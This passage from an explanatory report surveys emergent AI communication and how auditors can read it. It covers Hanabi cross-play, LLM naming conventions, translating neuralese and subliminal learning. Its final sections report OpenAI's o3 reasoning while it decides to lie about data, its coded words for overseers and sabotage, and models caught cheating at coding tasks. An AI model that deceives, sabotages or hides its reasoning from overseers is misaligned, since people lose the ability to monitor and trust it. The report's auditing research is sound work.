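In late July 2017, newspapers and websites reported an odd exchange between two of the bots, with lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Many said Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language, and some described engineers in a panic. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of both this paper and the one by Kottur and colleagues, replied in a public post that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as pulling the plug on an AI. He added that agents inventing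 their own languages was an established research topic with decades of publications. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) supports this, as it cites a 1997 paper on how agents learn to coordinate their communication.

The press story correctly reported that the language had drifted and that the researchers stopped training the bots in that way, but it got the motive wrong and went beyond the evidence in calling the result a language. Batra told the magazine *Fast Company* that an agent might, for example, repeat a word five times to ask for five items. This was an illustration, not a translation of the exchange, and *Deal or No Deal?* doesn't test what the drifted messages meant. The repeated words may have carried information, or they may have been leftovers that didn't lower the score. Someone could have found out by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other bot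 changed its offer.

### Playing with a stranger

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, lets researchers measure how private a convention is without decoding it. If agents do well with their training partners but badly with agents trained the same way in another run, they probably rely on something specific to their own run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't talk each pull one lever. They get 1 point if they pull the same one of nine identical levers, and 0.9 points if they both pull the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from different training runs have probably settled on different ones. Two strangers who each choose among the nine at random can expect only 0.11 points. They should both pull the tenth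 lever instead, because it is the only one they can single out without having met.

The ordinary method, self-play, looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that give the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂) together. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat as interchangeable, such as the nine levers. The agent has to do well on average against every relabelled version of its partner, so it gains nothing by settling on an arbitrary label.

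Other-Play would swap "velm" and "brask" for one of the office programs in half the rounds. Each swap reverses the sign of r − s, so the average chance of success is 50% whatever code the programs try. Other-Play therefore removes a wholly arbitrary code without replacing it with a readable one. The programs can then communicate only if the signals differ in some way that both can recognise without prior agreement.

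Hanabi, a cooperative card game, allows both kinds of signal. Each card has one of five colours and a rank from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and together they try to build a stack of each colour in rank order, for up to 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

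A hint truthfully identifies which cards are blue, for example, but partners can give it a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. A stranger who receives this hint learns which cards are blue but misses the instruction. Hu and colleagues found a case in which an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card".

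Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and had every pairing play 10,000 games. The basic method was a strong form of self-play. One addition, Other-Play, gave each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. Another had agents also predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger |
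|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with familiar partners are almost identical, so nobody could tell from them which agents had private conventions. With strangers, the self-play agents lost about nine-tenths of their points, while the agents with both additions lost about one-twelfth. Card prediction alone helped a lot, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on the literal meaning of hints.

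Relabelling the colours doesn't prevent every secret convention. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. Other agents trained this way tend to settle on a shared convention even in separate training runs. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), which treats Other-Play as the previous best method for playing with strangers, Other-Play agents often hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and the partner plays it without knowing its colour. This convention does well in cross-play because the other agents share it, but a person might not guess it.

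Hu and colleagues therefore also tested their best Other-Play agent with people. They asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with it and one with a leading self-play agent, without explaining either agent. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The difference is large for such a small experiment, but even the better agent scored about six points less with people than with separately trained agents of the same kind.

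A low cross-play score shows that something is private, but it may not be a code, since two agents can also fail together because their general strategies clash. A high score shows only that agents with the same kind of training can work together. Cross-play is most informative when the unfamiliar partners resemble whoever will have to understand the signals. For an audit, that means people, or at least models from another company.

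### Shared names among language models

All the agents described so far, except Facebook's, began without any human language. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human language, and it can pick up a convention without further training.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model. In each round, two copies each picked a name from the same list, such as a set of letters. They gained points if their picks matched; otherwise they lost points and saw what the other had picked. Each copy remembered only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still came to agree on a single name.

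Groups tended to settle on certain names even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, so the bias came from their repeated interactions. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name, and once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to it. Somebody who controls a few agents could in principle change a group's convention in the same way, without giving the others any instruction that an auditor could find.

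This is evidence of a convention but hardly of a private vocabulary. The researchers supplied the list of names, there was only one thing to name, and anyone who read the last few rounds could see which name the agents had settled on. Similarly, a group of AI assistants in an office might all come to write "velm" on archived files. Someone reading the log could see when the word took over, but couldn't tell why from any single entry.

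People and language models can also build an artificial vocabulary together. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Kouwenhoven and colleagues had pairs use made-up words to refer to things. Each pair was two people, two language models or one of each. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked reliably. The vocabularies from pairs of language models differed subtly from those from pairs of people, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to the human ones.

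This result is more encouraging than the tangram games of Jones and colleagues, in which a person and GPT-5 did worse than two people or two copies of GPT-5, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. One possible reason for the better result is that neither partner had ordinary names for the things, so the model couldn't keep to its own long descriptions. The result doesn't show whether an outsider could have understood a mixed pair's words.

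### From toy games to deployed systems

The toy agents learn under conditions that rarely apply to an office assistant. Chaabouni's networks trained on about 1.28 billion examples, and every update adjusted both networks to suit each other. A deployed assistant's weights usually stay the same while people use it, and no shared reward adjusts the assistant and its partner after every message. Even recent experiments can be very small. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use two agents, seven symbols and episodes of ten steps. They chose a minimal world so that they could trace whatever the agents developed to the demands of the task and rule out human text as its source.

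Darius and colleagues imagine this on a larger scale, in an electricity grid run by many learning agents. The agents develop their own signals for balancing supply and demand, and their engineers can't read them. The signals also keep changing, so security software has no stable baseline for detecting unusual traffic. An attacker who learns the code could send false messages that the other agents trust. Darius and colleagues based this hypothetical scenario on existing research. It assumes that the grid's operators would let agents invent their messages during training, though they could instead require a fixed format with a published meaning for each field.

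The toy results apply most directly if a company trains several agents together, rewards them only for joint success and doesn't restrict what they write to each other. The Facebook case suggests starting with human language doesn't remove the problem, because the bots drifted from English once the researchers trained both of them. The naming games are a better guide to two models that only exchange messages after their training has ended. In those games, the convention is in the text that the models have read.

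A company that trains agents together could test them with cross-play before deploying them. Engineers would replace one agent with another from a separate training run and measure how much the team's score falls. If it falls as far as it did for the self-play agents in Hanabi, the team probably depends on conventions no one has written down, even if every message in its log looks like an ordinary hint.

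## How well can researchers read a code that agents have invented?

Cross-play can show that two agents rely on a private code, but not what its signals mean. To find out, researchers usually look for patterns linking the messages to what the sender saw. Some of these patterns had no effect on the receiver, and others had a different meaning from the obvious one.

### Scoring how orderly a code is

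Suppose a sender describes a red circle as aa, a red square as ab, a blue circle as ba and a blue square as bb. The first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Topographic similarity measures this kind of order. It is the correlation, across pairs of meanings, between how different the two meanings are and how different their messages are.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) uses a version in which the researcher takes every pair of objects and counts the properties in which they differ and the changes needed to turn one object's message into the other's. The researcher then correlates the two lists of numbers. The last column of this table shows what happens if the sender swaps the last two messages, so that the message for the blue circle becomes bb and the message for the blue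 square becomes ba.

| Pair of objects | Properties that differ | Letters that differ | Letters that differ after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original code matches the objects exactly and scores 1. After the exchange the score falls to −0.5, although every object still has its own message and the agents can communicate just as well. The new code isn't hard to learn either, because the first letter still gives the colour, and "a" as the second letter means a circle for a red object and a square for a blue one.

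In a small game, a code can also get a high score by chance. Of the 24 ways to assign four messages to four objects, 8 get a perfect score of 1 and 16 get −0.5, so a sender that picked its code at random would get a perfect score a third of the time. This becomes very unlikely with more objects.

The score also leaves out the receiver, so it can't show whether communication succeeds. Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained agents on simple drawings and on photographs. With the drawings, the codes scored 0.13 to 0.24, and receivers found the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time. With the photographs, the scores were near zero, but receivers were right about 95% of the time. The two sets of pictures differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the scores alone would not have shown which agents were doing well.

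### Does the receiver use the message?

A message can vary with what the sender sees or plans without affecting what any receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where the message depends in some way on the sender's observations or actions, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

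Lowe and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a game in which two agents exchange messages and then each choose an action. The rewards depend on both choices and change every round, and both agents can see them before acting. After training, the messages seemed to indicate the sender's next action. The researchers measured this as mutual information, which is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. With two actions per agent, it was 0.20 for the agents' own messages and 0.001 for random ones.

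But the agents were not using each other's messages. In another version of the experiment, each agent received a random message during training instead of its partner's. The agents could not have learned anything from these messages, yet the link between what they sent and what they did was just as strong (0.198 against 0.202).

Lowe and colleagues traced the link between message and action to the agents' design, in which the same network layers produced both. To choose good actions, those layers had to distinguish situations that called for different actions, so the message varied with the action too. The link appeared even in agents whose message output had not been trained, and it almost disappeared (0.028) when a separate network produced the messages. The receiver did not need the message, because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the table of rewards.

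The direct test is to intervene. The tester freezes a situation, replaces the message with each of the other possible messages in turn, and watches how the receiver's action changes. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication. For one situation it is

Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where the sum runs over all messages m and actions a. Here p(m) is how likely the sender is to choose the message, p(a | m) is how likely the receiver is to take the action after it, and p(a) is how likely the action is overall. The tester then averages over many situations. Suppose one office program sends "velm" or "brask" equally often about a certain file, and a second program archives the file 90% of the time after "velm" and 10% of the time after "brask". The influence is then about 0.53 bits. If the second program archives the file 90% of the time after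 either word, the influence is zero, even if a year of logs shows "velm" next to nearly every archived file.

In Lowe's two-action game, changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of test rounds. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9%.

Correlations can also miss communication. Suppose one agent always announces its choice truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. If the rewards change between rounds, the best reply to the same announcement changes too. Over many rounds, announcements and replies are uncorrelated in the log, even though the second agent uses every announcement. A test has to hold the rewards fixed to detect this.

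Replacing the message is also a better test than removing it, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input. A receiver may do worse without a message even if the message contained nothing useful. Wu and Xiao had a similar problem with agents that receive an echo of their own last message. Silencing the echo removes information, but it also gives the agent an unusual input. As a control, they trained other agents on echoes from a different episode, which look just as normal but are unrelated to the current message.

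*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, accepts causal influence as the deciding measure of whether a receiver listens. Passing this test proves little about what the messages mean, because one message that changes the receiver's behaviour is enough to count as positive listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter definition that also measures how sensitive the receiver is to different messages.

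### Object names that worked on noise

Changing what the sender sees can show what a message is about. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender used symbols to indicate which photograph the receiver should pick, and some of the symbols seemed to correspond to kinds of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with 100 symbols and tested trained agents on random noise instead of photographs. An agent that uses a symbol to mean "dolphin" should have trouble with images that contain no objects. The agents still picked the right target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

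Bouchacourt and Baroni also switched only which input was the target in pairs of noise inputs. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs, so the symbols probably express a comparison between the two inputs rather than name anything in either one. The two-symbol code of Lazaridou and colleagues seemed to work the same way.

The agents' internal representations support the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar every pair of pictures was in each agent's representations and in the original image data, then correlated the results. The correlation was 0.98 between sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between either agent and the image data. The agents had come to represent the pictures similarly, but in a way a person would not recognise. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image data but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin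 in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the image data and 0.94 in the sender.

In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of object, such as two beavers. Agents trained on this version succeeded 83% of the time on new photographs, so they must have found something that pictures of the same kind of object tend to share. But they also succeeded 87% of the time on noise, so whatever they used wasn't found only in pictures of objects.

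*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that agents in such studies usually receive their image data from a fixed, pretrained vision network. The results therefore concern how the code relates to that data, and agents that learn to process images themselves might behave differently. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents that started from raw pixels reached 93.7% accuracy, but the researchers found the codes very unstable and too dependent on the particular game.

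### Translating by matching beliefs

Once a tester knows that messages matter, the next task is to translate them. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies agents whose messages are lists of numbers, which it calls neuralese. Nobody has a text in both neuralese and English, so an ordinary translation program has no examples to learn from. But people can play the same games as the agents, so the paper treats two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

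Let z be a message, x_a what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. The belief that the message produces is p(x_a | z, x_b), the probability of each thing the speaker might be seeing. The program estimates it for neuralese from the agents' behaviour and for English from records of people playing. It then chooses the English phrase z′ with the smallest value of

q(z, z′) = E [ D( p(x_a | z, x_b) ‖ p(x_a | z′, x_b) ) ]

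D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E averages it over the contexts in which the messages might occur.

Suppose a message from one office program should make a listener 90% sure that a file is due for archiving and 10% sure that it is due for deletion. When people do the same job, "the old one" indicates an 80% probability of archiving, and "the private one" indicates 30%. The divergence between the message's probabilities and those for "the old one" is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. For "the private one", it is about 0.79. The program translates the message as "the old one" because its divergence is lower.

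Andreas and colleagues considered matching the listener's actions instead, but showed that this can produce a false translation. In their example, the only available phrases say that a shape has few sides or many sides. The speaker means a hexagon, but the listener pulls the right lever only if it hears "few". A translator that matched only actions would therefore choose "few", which produces the right action but would mislead an auditor, who needs the true description.

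Belief matching still limits the damage to performance. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who receives translations with a divergence of at most D loses at most √(2D) in reward on average. For D = 0.037, that limit is 0.27, so the loss could be considerable even when the translation is fairly close.

The results were good in simple games but weak in a more complicated one. In games about colours and pictures of birds, belief matching did better than both random translation and a conventional method, which picks the phrase people would most likely use in the same situations. Andreas and colleagues then tried a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to avoid a collision. They collected more than 2,000 messages from nearly 400 games between people.

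The researchers tested the translations with a program that imitates a human listener and agrees with real people 77% of the time in this game. The program had to pick which of two situations the speaker had been in. With messages from people, it was right 77% of the time. With translated neuralese, it was right 57% of the time, so an auditor relying on the translations would do little better than by guessing. Random translations scored 50%, and the conventional method scored 45%.

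They also translated human messages into neuralese and let an agent drive using the translations. The average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two agents that shared a code. The first two cases differed only in the translations, so the agents must have been using some of what the messages conveyed. The translation of a single message doesn't show this, because the method calculates what an ideal listener should conclude and would assign a meaning even to a message that the real receiver ignores. It also chooses from phrases that people used in the game, and must return one even if none fits.

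### Searching messages for rules

The Automated Semantic Rules Detection algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues looks for parts of a message that go with a property of the picture. It works in four steps:

1. It sorts the messages by the value of one property, for example into messages about circles and messages about squares.
2. Within each group, it finds the positions where every message has the same symbol.
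3. If there are several such positions, it records their symbols as a combination.
4. It discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups, since these can't distinguish anything.

In the original code for coloured shapes, the circles are aa and ba, and the squares are ab and bb. The algorithm finds that "a" in second place goes with circles and "b" with squares. After the exchange, the circles are aa and bb, which share no letter, so the algorithm finds a rule for colour but none for shape. It would find the missing rule only if the researcher had thought to define an extra category containing red circles and blue squares. Vanderplaetse and colleagues allow such combined categories, which they call hyperattributes.

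Each drawing contained two shapes in one of four arrangements, such as one above the other. The algorithm found 6, 8 or 10 rules, depending on how the agents processed the images. In the six-rule code, messages were ten symbols long, and seven of the symbols never changed. When the other three were all the symbol 10, the drawing contained two different filled shapes. The algorithm also showed that no symbol corresponded to the arrangement, so the senders apparently never conveyed it.

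For the photographs, it found between 12 and 25 rules per sender, but these were less useful. One sender used a string of symbols for "skateboarding" whose parts had no meaning of their own. With rules like this, the list was not much shorter than a dictionary.

All these rules are correlations, because Vanderplaetse and colleagues didn't change a symbol to see whether the receiver would choose a different picture. They also removed rare messages from the drawing data before analyzing it. If a sender used several messages for the same combination of shapes and arrangement, they kept only those that made up at least 15% of the total. This makes the main rules easier to find, but an auditor would need to keep a message about a missing contract even if a program sent it only once.

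### Translation from text alone

Goldwasser and colleagues examined unsupervised translation for whale calls. This method would need only messages and human text, with no record of what either was about. It is poorly suited to codes from small games. Chaabouni and colleagues found that common items can have the longest messages, and even Boldt and Mortensen's best codes lacked the word frequencies of a human language. A translator that matched common messages with common words could easily be wrong throughout.

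Wu and Xiao tentatively propose different methods for codes of different sizes. Researchers can analyse a small code by removing or corrupting messages to see what changes. For a larger one, they could show a language model examples of messages with the situations in which agents sent them, and ask it to describe the code. For the largest, they could train a new model on the agents' messages and then align it with human language. Wu and Xiao also expect some mid-sized codes to be too complicated to analyse by hand but to provide too little data for a model to learn them. A language model's description would need checking, for instance by using it to predict what the receiver will do with a new message.

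### Agents that agree for the wrong reasons

Even two agents that succeed every time may use a signal differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) places a sender and a receiver in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Both then receive the same reward. The sender never sees the switch, the receiver never sees the light, and neither knows which action suits which colour. The agents take turns in the two roles.

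Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. Two agents can then get every round right with these habits:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends for red | velm | brask |
| Sends for green | brask | velm |
| On hearing "velm" | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| On hearing "brask" | opens the switch | closes the switch |

When agent A sees red, it sends "velm", and agent B correctly opens the switch. But A would have closed the switch if it had received "velm" itself. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding.

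In 1,000 runs of the experiment, pairs of agents always earned the full reward after 10,000 rounds, but the receiver did what the sender would have done in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the runs the two always agreed, and in another 40% they never did.

"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word, because the pair has two one-way codes that both work. An outsider could still be misled, since a glossary with one entry for "velm" would be wrong half the time unless the entry included the speaker. The agents could be misled too. If A assumed that B understood "velm" as A does, it would conclude that a red light requires a closed switch.

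When a third agent joined one of these pairs, the group averaged only 80% of the maximum reward, even after another 10,000 rounds. Groups that started with three agents averaged 99%, and 98% of the time the receiver did what the sender would have done. A fourth agent could join these groups without lasting trouble.

A third agent helps because B has to understand both A and C. B has only one response to "velm", so A and C must use the word the same way. The same argument applies to every other pair of senders, so all the agents end up sharing one code. The argument fails if some agents never meet. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three apart during training, the misunderstandings returned, and the group's reward was only 71% of the maximum once those two were allowed to interact.

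The office user who says "velm" to one assistant is in the same position as the original pair of agents, except that the user only sends the word and never receives it. A colleague who used the same word with the same assistant might reveal a difference in interpretation that the user would never notice.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Data can affect a model even when no reader can find a message in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked for its limits.

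Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instructions about cats, but it may become much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

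Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen2.5-7B and also in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. Nobody in these experiments chose a secret code. In earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, the effect disappeared when they excluded the numbers on which teacher and student would have made different predictions from training. The preference therefore seems to pass from teacher to student through small differences in which numbers the teacher generates.

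The effect depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. Their width, r, is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction. In Qwen, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. Preferences weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred.

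The student also needs a familiar prompt to show the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with its standard prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in less than 1% when tested with the Qwen prompt.

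Nief and colleagues also switched the learned correction on and off at individual words. Most of the effect remained when they applied the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and nearly all of it disappeared when they applied the correction everywhere else.

They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel, which seems right for the small open models they tested. They couldn't check whether the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same explanation, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, an auditor should not assume that training data is harmless because it contains only numbers, or that a model is unaffected because it gave normal answers under a different prompt.

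### Which readings survive an intervention

The table compares what a code or data set seemed to show with what happened when researchers changed something.

| Reading | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use each other's announcements (Lowe and colleagues) | The message | The other agent's action almost never changed |
| Symbols name objects (Bouchacourt and Baroni) | Photographs became noise | Agents still succeeded |
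| Symbols compare two inputs (Bouchacourt and Baroni) | Which input was the target | The symbol changed in over 99% of pairs |
| Translations preserve some meaning (Andreas and colleagues) | Matched translations replaced random ones | Reward rose from 1.35 to 1.54 |
| Symbols stand for filled shapes (Vanderplaetse and colleagues) | Nothing | Still only a correlation |
| Successful partners share meanings (Kondylidis and colleagues) | A new partner joined | Many groups failed |
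| Number lists can pass on a preference (Nief and colleagues) | The prompt and the learned correction | The preference appeared or disappeared |

The readings that hold up show that a signal makes a difference, or roughly what kind of difference, but none provides a full glossary. Because they still have the trained agents, researchers could test the rule about filled shapes in an afternoon by changing one symbol and checking whether the receiver picks a different drawing. An auditor who has only the messages and the actions that followed can find the same correlations, but cannot send a different message to see what would have happened.

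## Why does the written reasoning of some language models become hard to read?

The office assistant's chain of thought can help an auditor only if it is in language the auditor can follow. The chains of thought of some language models have drifted away from ordinary language, although no user gave the models any private words. This is the best-documented drift of this kind in released models, whereas most of the codes that learning agents invented come from small laboratory games.

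Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The basic reward depends on the final answer, so it doesn't directly favour reasoning that a person can read. Reading the reasoning still helps overseers. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues looked for the most common ways a model cheated at coding tasks. They caught about 60% of the cheating from the code alone and 95% when they also read the chain of thought.

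### Fourteen models and a science test

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek, QwQ and Qwen3 from Alibaba, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four, included for comparison, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

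Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. Jose illustrates the scale with R1's reasoning about how many products a reaction of bromobenzene can have, cut into chunks of about 5,000 characters. A chunk of ordinary sentences scores 1, and one with some condensed wording scores 3. A chunk that scores 5 has the composer Sibelius's name in the middle of a chemical name. One that scores 8 includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts", although R1 also states its answer there, surrounded by nonsense. Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor.

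Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, but all of them returned to readable text for the final answer. The reasoning usually started out clear and got worse. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was probably the cause. The effect of size is less clear, because Jose's blog post reports little connection between a reasoning model's size and its legibility, while the abstract of Jose's conference paper reports that larger models with the same kind of training tend to be harder to read.

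### The same model on another server

Much of R1's nonsense probably came from the computers that ran it. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passed the requests to Targon, a company that hosts AI models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected a faulty set-up because they had found R1's reasoning perfectly readable. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, they ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita.

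| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (the new run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the new run, no chain of thought scored above 5 for illegibility. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. On questions where Jose's run had an average illegibility of at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% of the time on Novita. If the odd words had been an efficient private notation, the more readable run should have done worse.

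Jose accepted the criticism, replying that bad server set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose thought the results for the Qwen models depended less on the host, but wasn't confident. The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is also weaker, since a difference between servers could be mistaken for an effect of training.

R1-Zero may be a better example of drift. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero repeated itself and mixed languages, and that it added training on readable reasoning to correct this when developing R1. That report doesn't depend on Targon, but repetition and mixed languages are much milder problems than the nonsense in Jose's examples.

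### Cutting off the unreadable part

Jose tested whether illegible text helps a model by cutting QwQ's reasoning at the first chunk that scored 6 or more. A fresh copy of the model received only the text before the cut and had to answer immediately, because it would often write at least as much again if allowed to continue reasoning.

QwQ did much worse after the cut. Jose's blog post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers, while the abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. The 36% is probably the rise in the number of wrong answers, and the 53% the fall in the number of right ones. For example, if QwQ originally got 40 questions right and 60 wrong, and the cut turned 21 right answers into wrong ones, right answers would fall by about 53%, from 40 to 19, and wrong answers would rise by 35%, from 60 to 81. The two figures needn't correspond exactly, because the grading also allowed for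 partly correct answers.

The cut removes everything after the first bad chunk, including any readable steps that come later, so the drop doesn't show that the strange words themselves did anything. If QwQ worked out the answer in a clear sentence just after a page of nonsense, the cut would remove that sentence too, and the resulting drop would look like evidence that the nonsense was useful. Jose got similar results with smaller chunks of 500 characters, but that version of the test also removes all the later text.

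A critic replying to Jose's post proposed deleting only the nonsensical words and then training the model on the cleaned reasoning, so that it could adapt to their absence. Neither ran the experiment, but the critic was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for text as strange as that of OpenAI's o3, because even capable models have trouble telling which odd words matter.

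Extra text can also improve a model's answers even if there is nothing in it to decode. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of maths problems. The model got 45% right without filler. Its score rose slightly, to 51%, with either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text). A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens give it more computation before it has to answer.

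In Jose's other experiment, QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose calculated the correlation, for each question, between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. It averaged 0.061, which accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in success. By this measure, unreadable reasoning led to correct answers about as often as readable reasoning did.

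This fits with a large drop in the truncation test, because illegible reasoning could be better than stopping early and still be no better than clear reasoning of the same length. One reader of Jose's post gave QwQ whole chains of thought and sampled several answers from each. Chains that were less legible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared when the reader controlled for length. Nothing in these experiments suggests that QwQ had found a language that works better than English.

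### What o3 meant by "watchers"

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is a stronger example because its odd words recur. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published samples of o3's reasoning in a paper on training models not to scheme. In one sample, o3 writes "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data, and shortly afterwards writes "disclaim disclaim watchers". The researchers found that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text.

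The same few words keep appearing in o3's reasoning, which wouldn't happen if a faulty server were picking words at random. They were also more common when o3 answered GPQA questions than in tests for scheming, so they can't be a code that o3 used only for misconduct. An auditor who treated every "disclaim" as a warning sign would mostly flag ordinary science problems.

Readers can work out some of the meanings from context. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, "watchers" apparently refers to human overseers, "fudge" to sabotage, and "cunning" to getting around constraints. "Illusions" and "overshadows" seem to mean different things in different places, and some combinations can't be interpreted. Jose points out that a reader who has seen "watchers" in clearer passages can flag the word in a garbled one. But when Jose asked an older Claude model to explain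 a garbled passage without such examples, it said only that it was confused. The published glosses therefore amount to a partial glossary that readers compiled from many conversations.

These interpretations are also based only on reading the text. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents used symbols that seemed to name objects, but the same symbols also worked when the agents were shown random noise. The equivalent test for o3 would be to replace "watchers" with "human overseers" in the middle of its reasoning. If the interpretation is right, o3 should continue in the same way, and substituting an unrelated word should change what it does. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI shows users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

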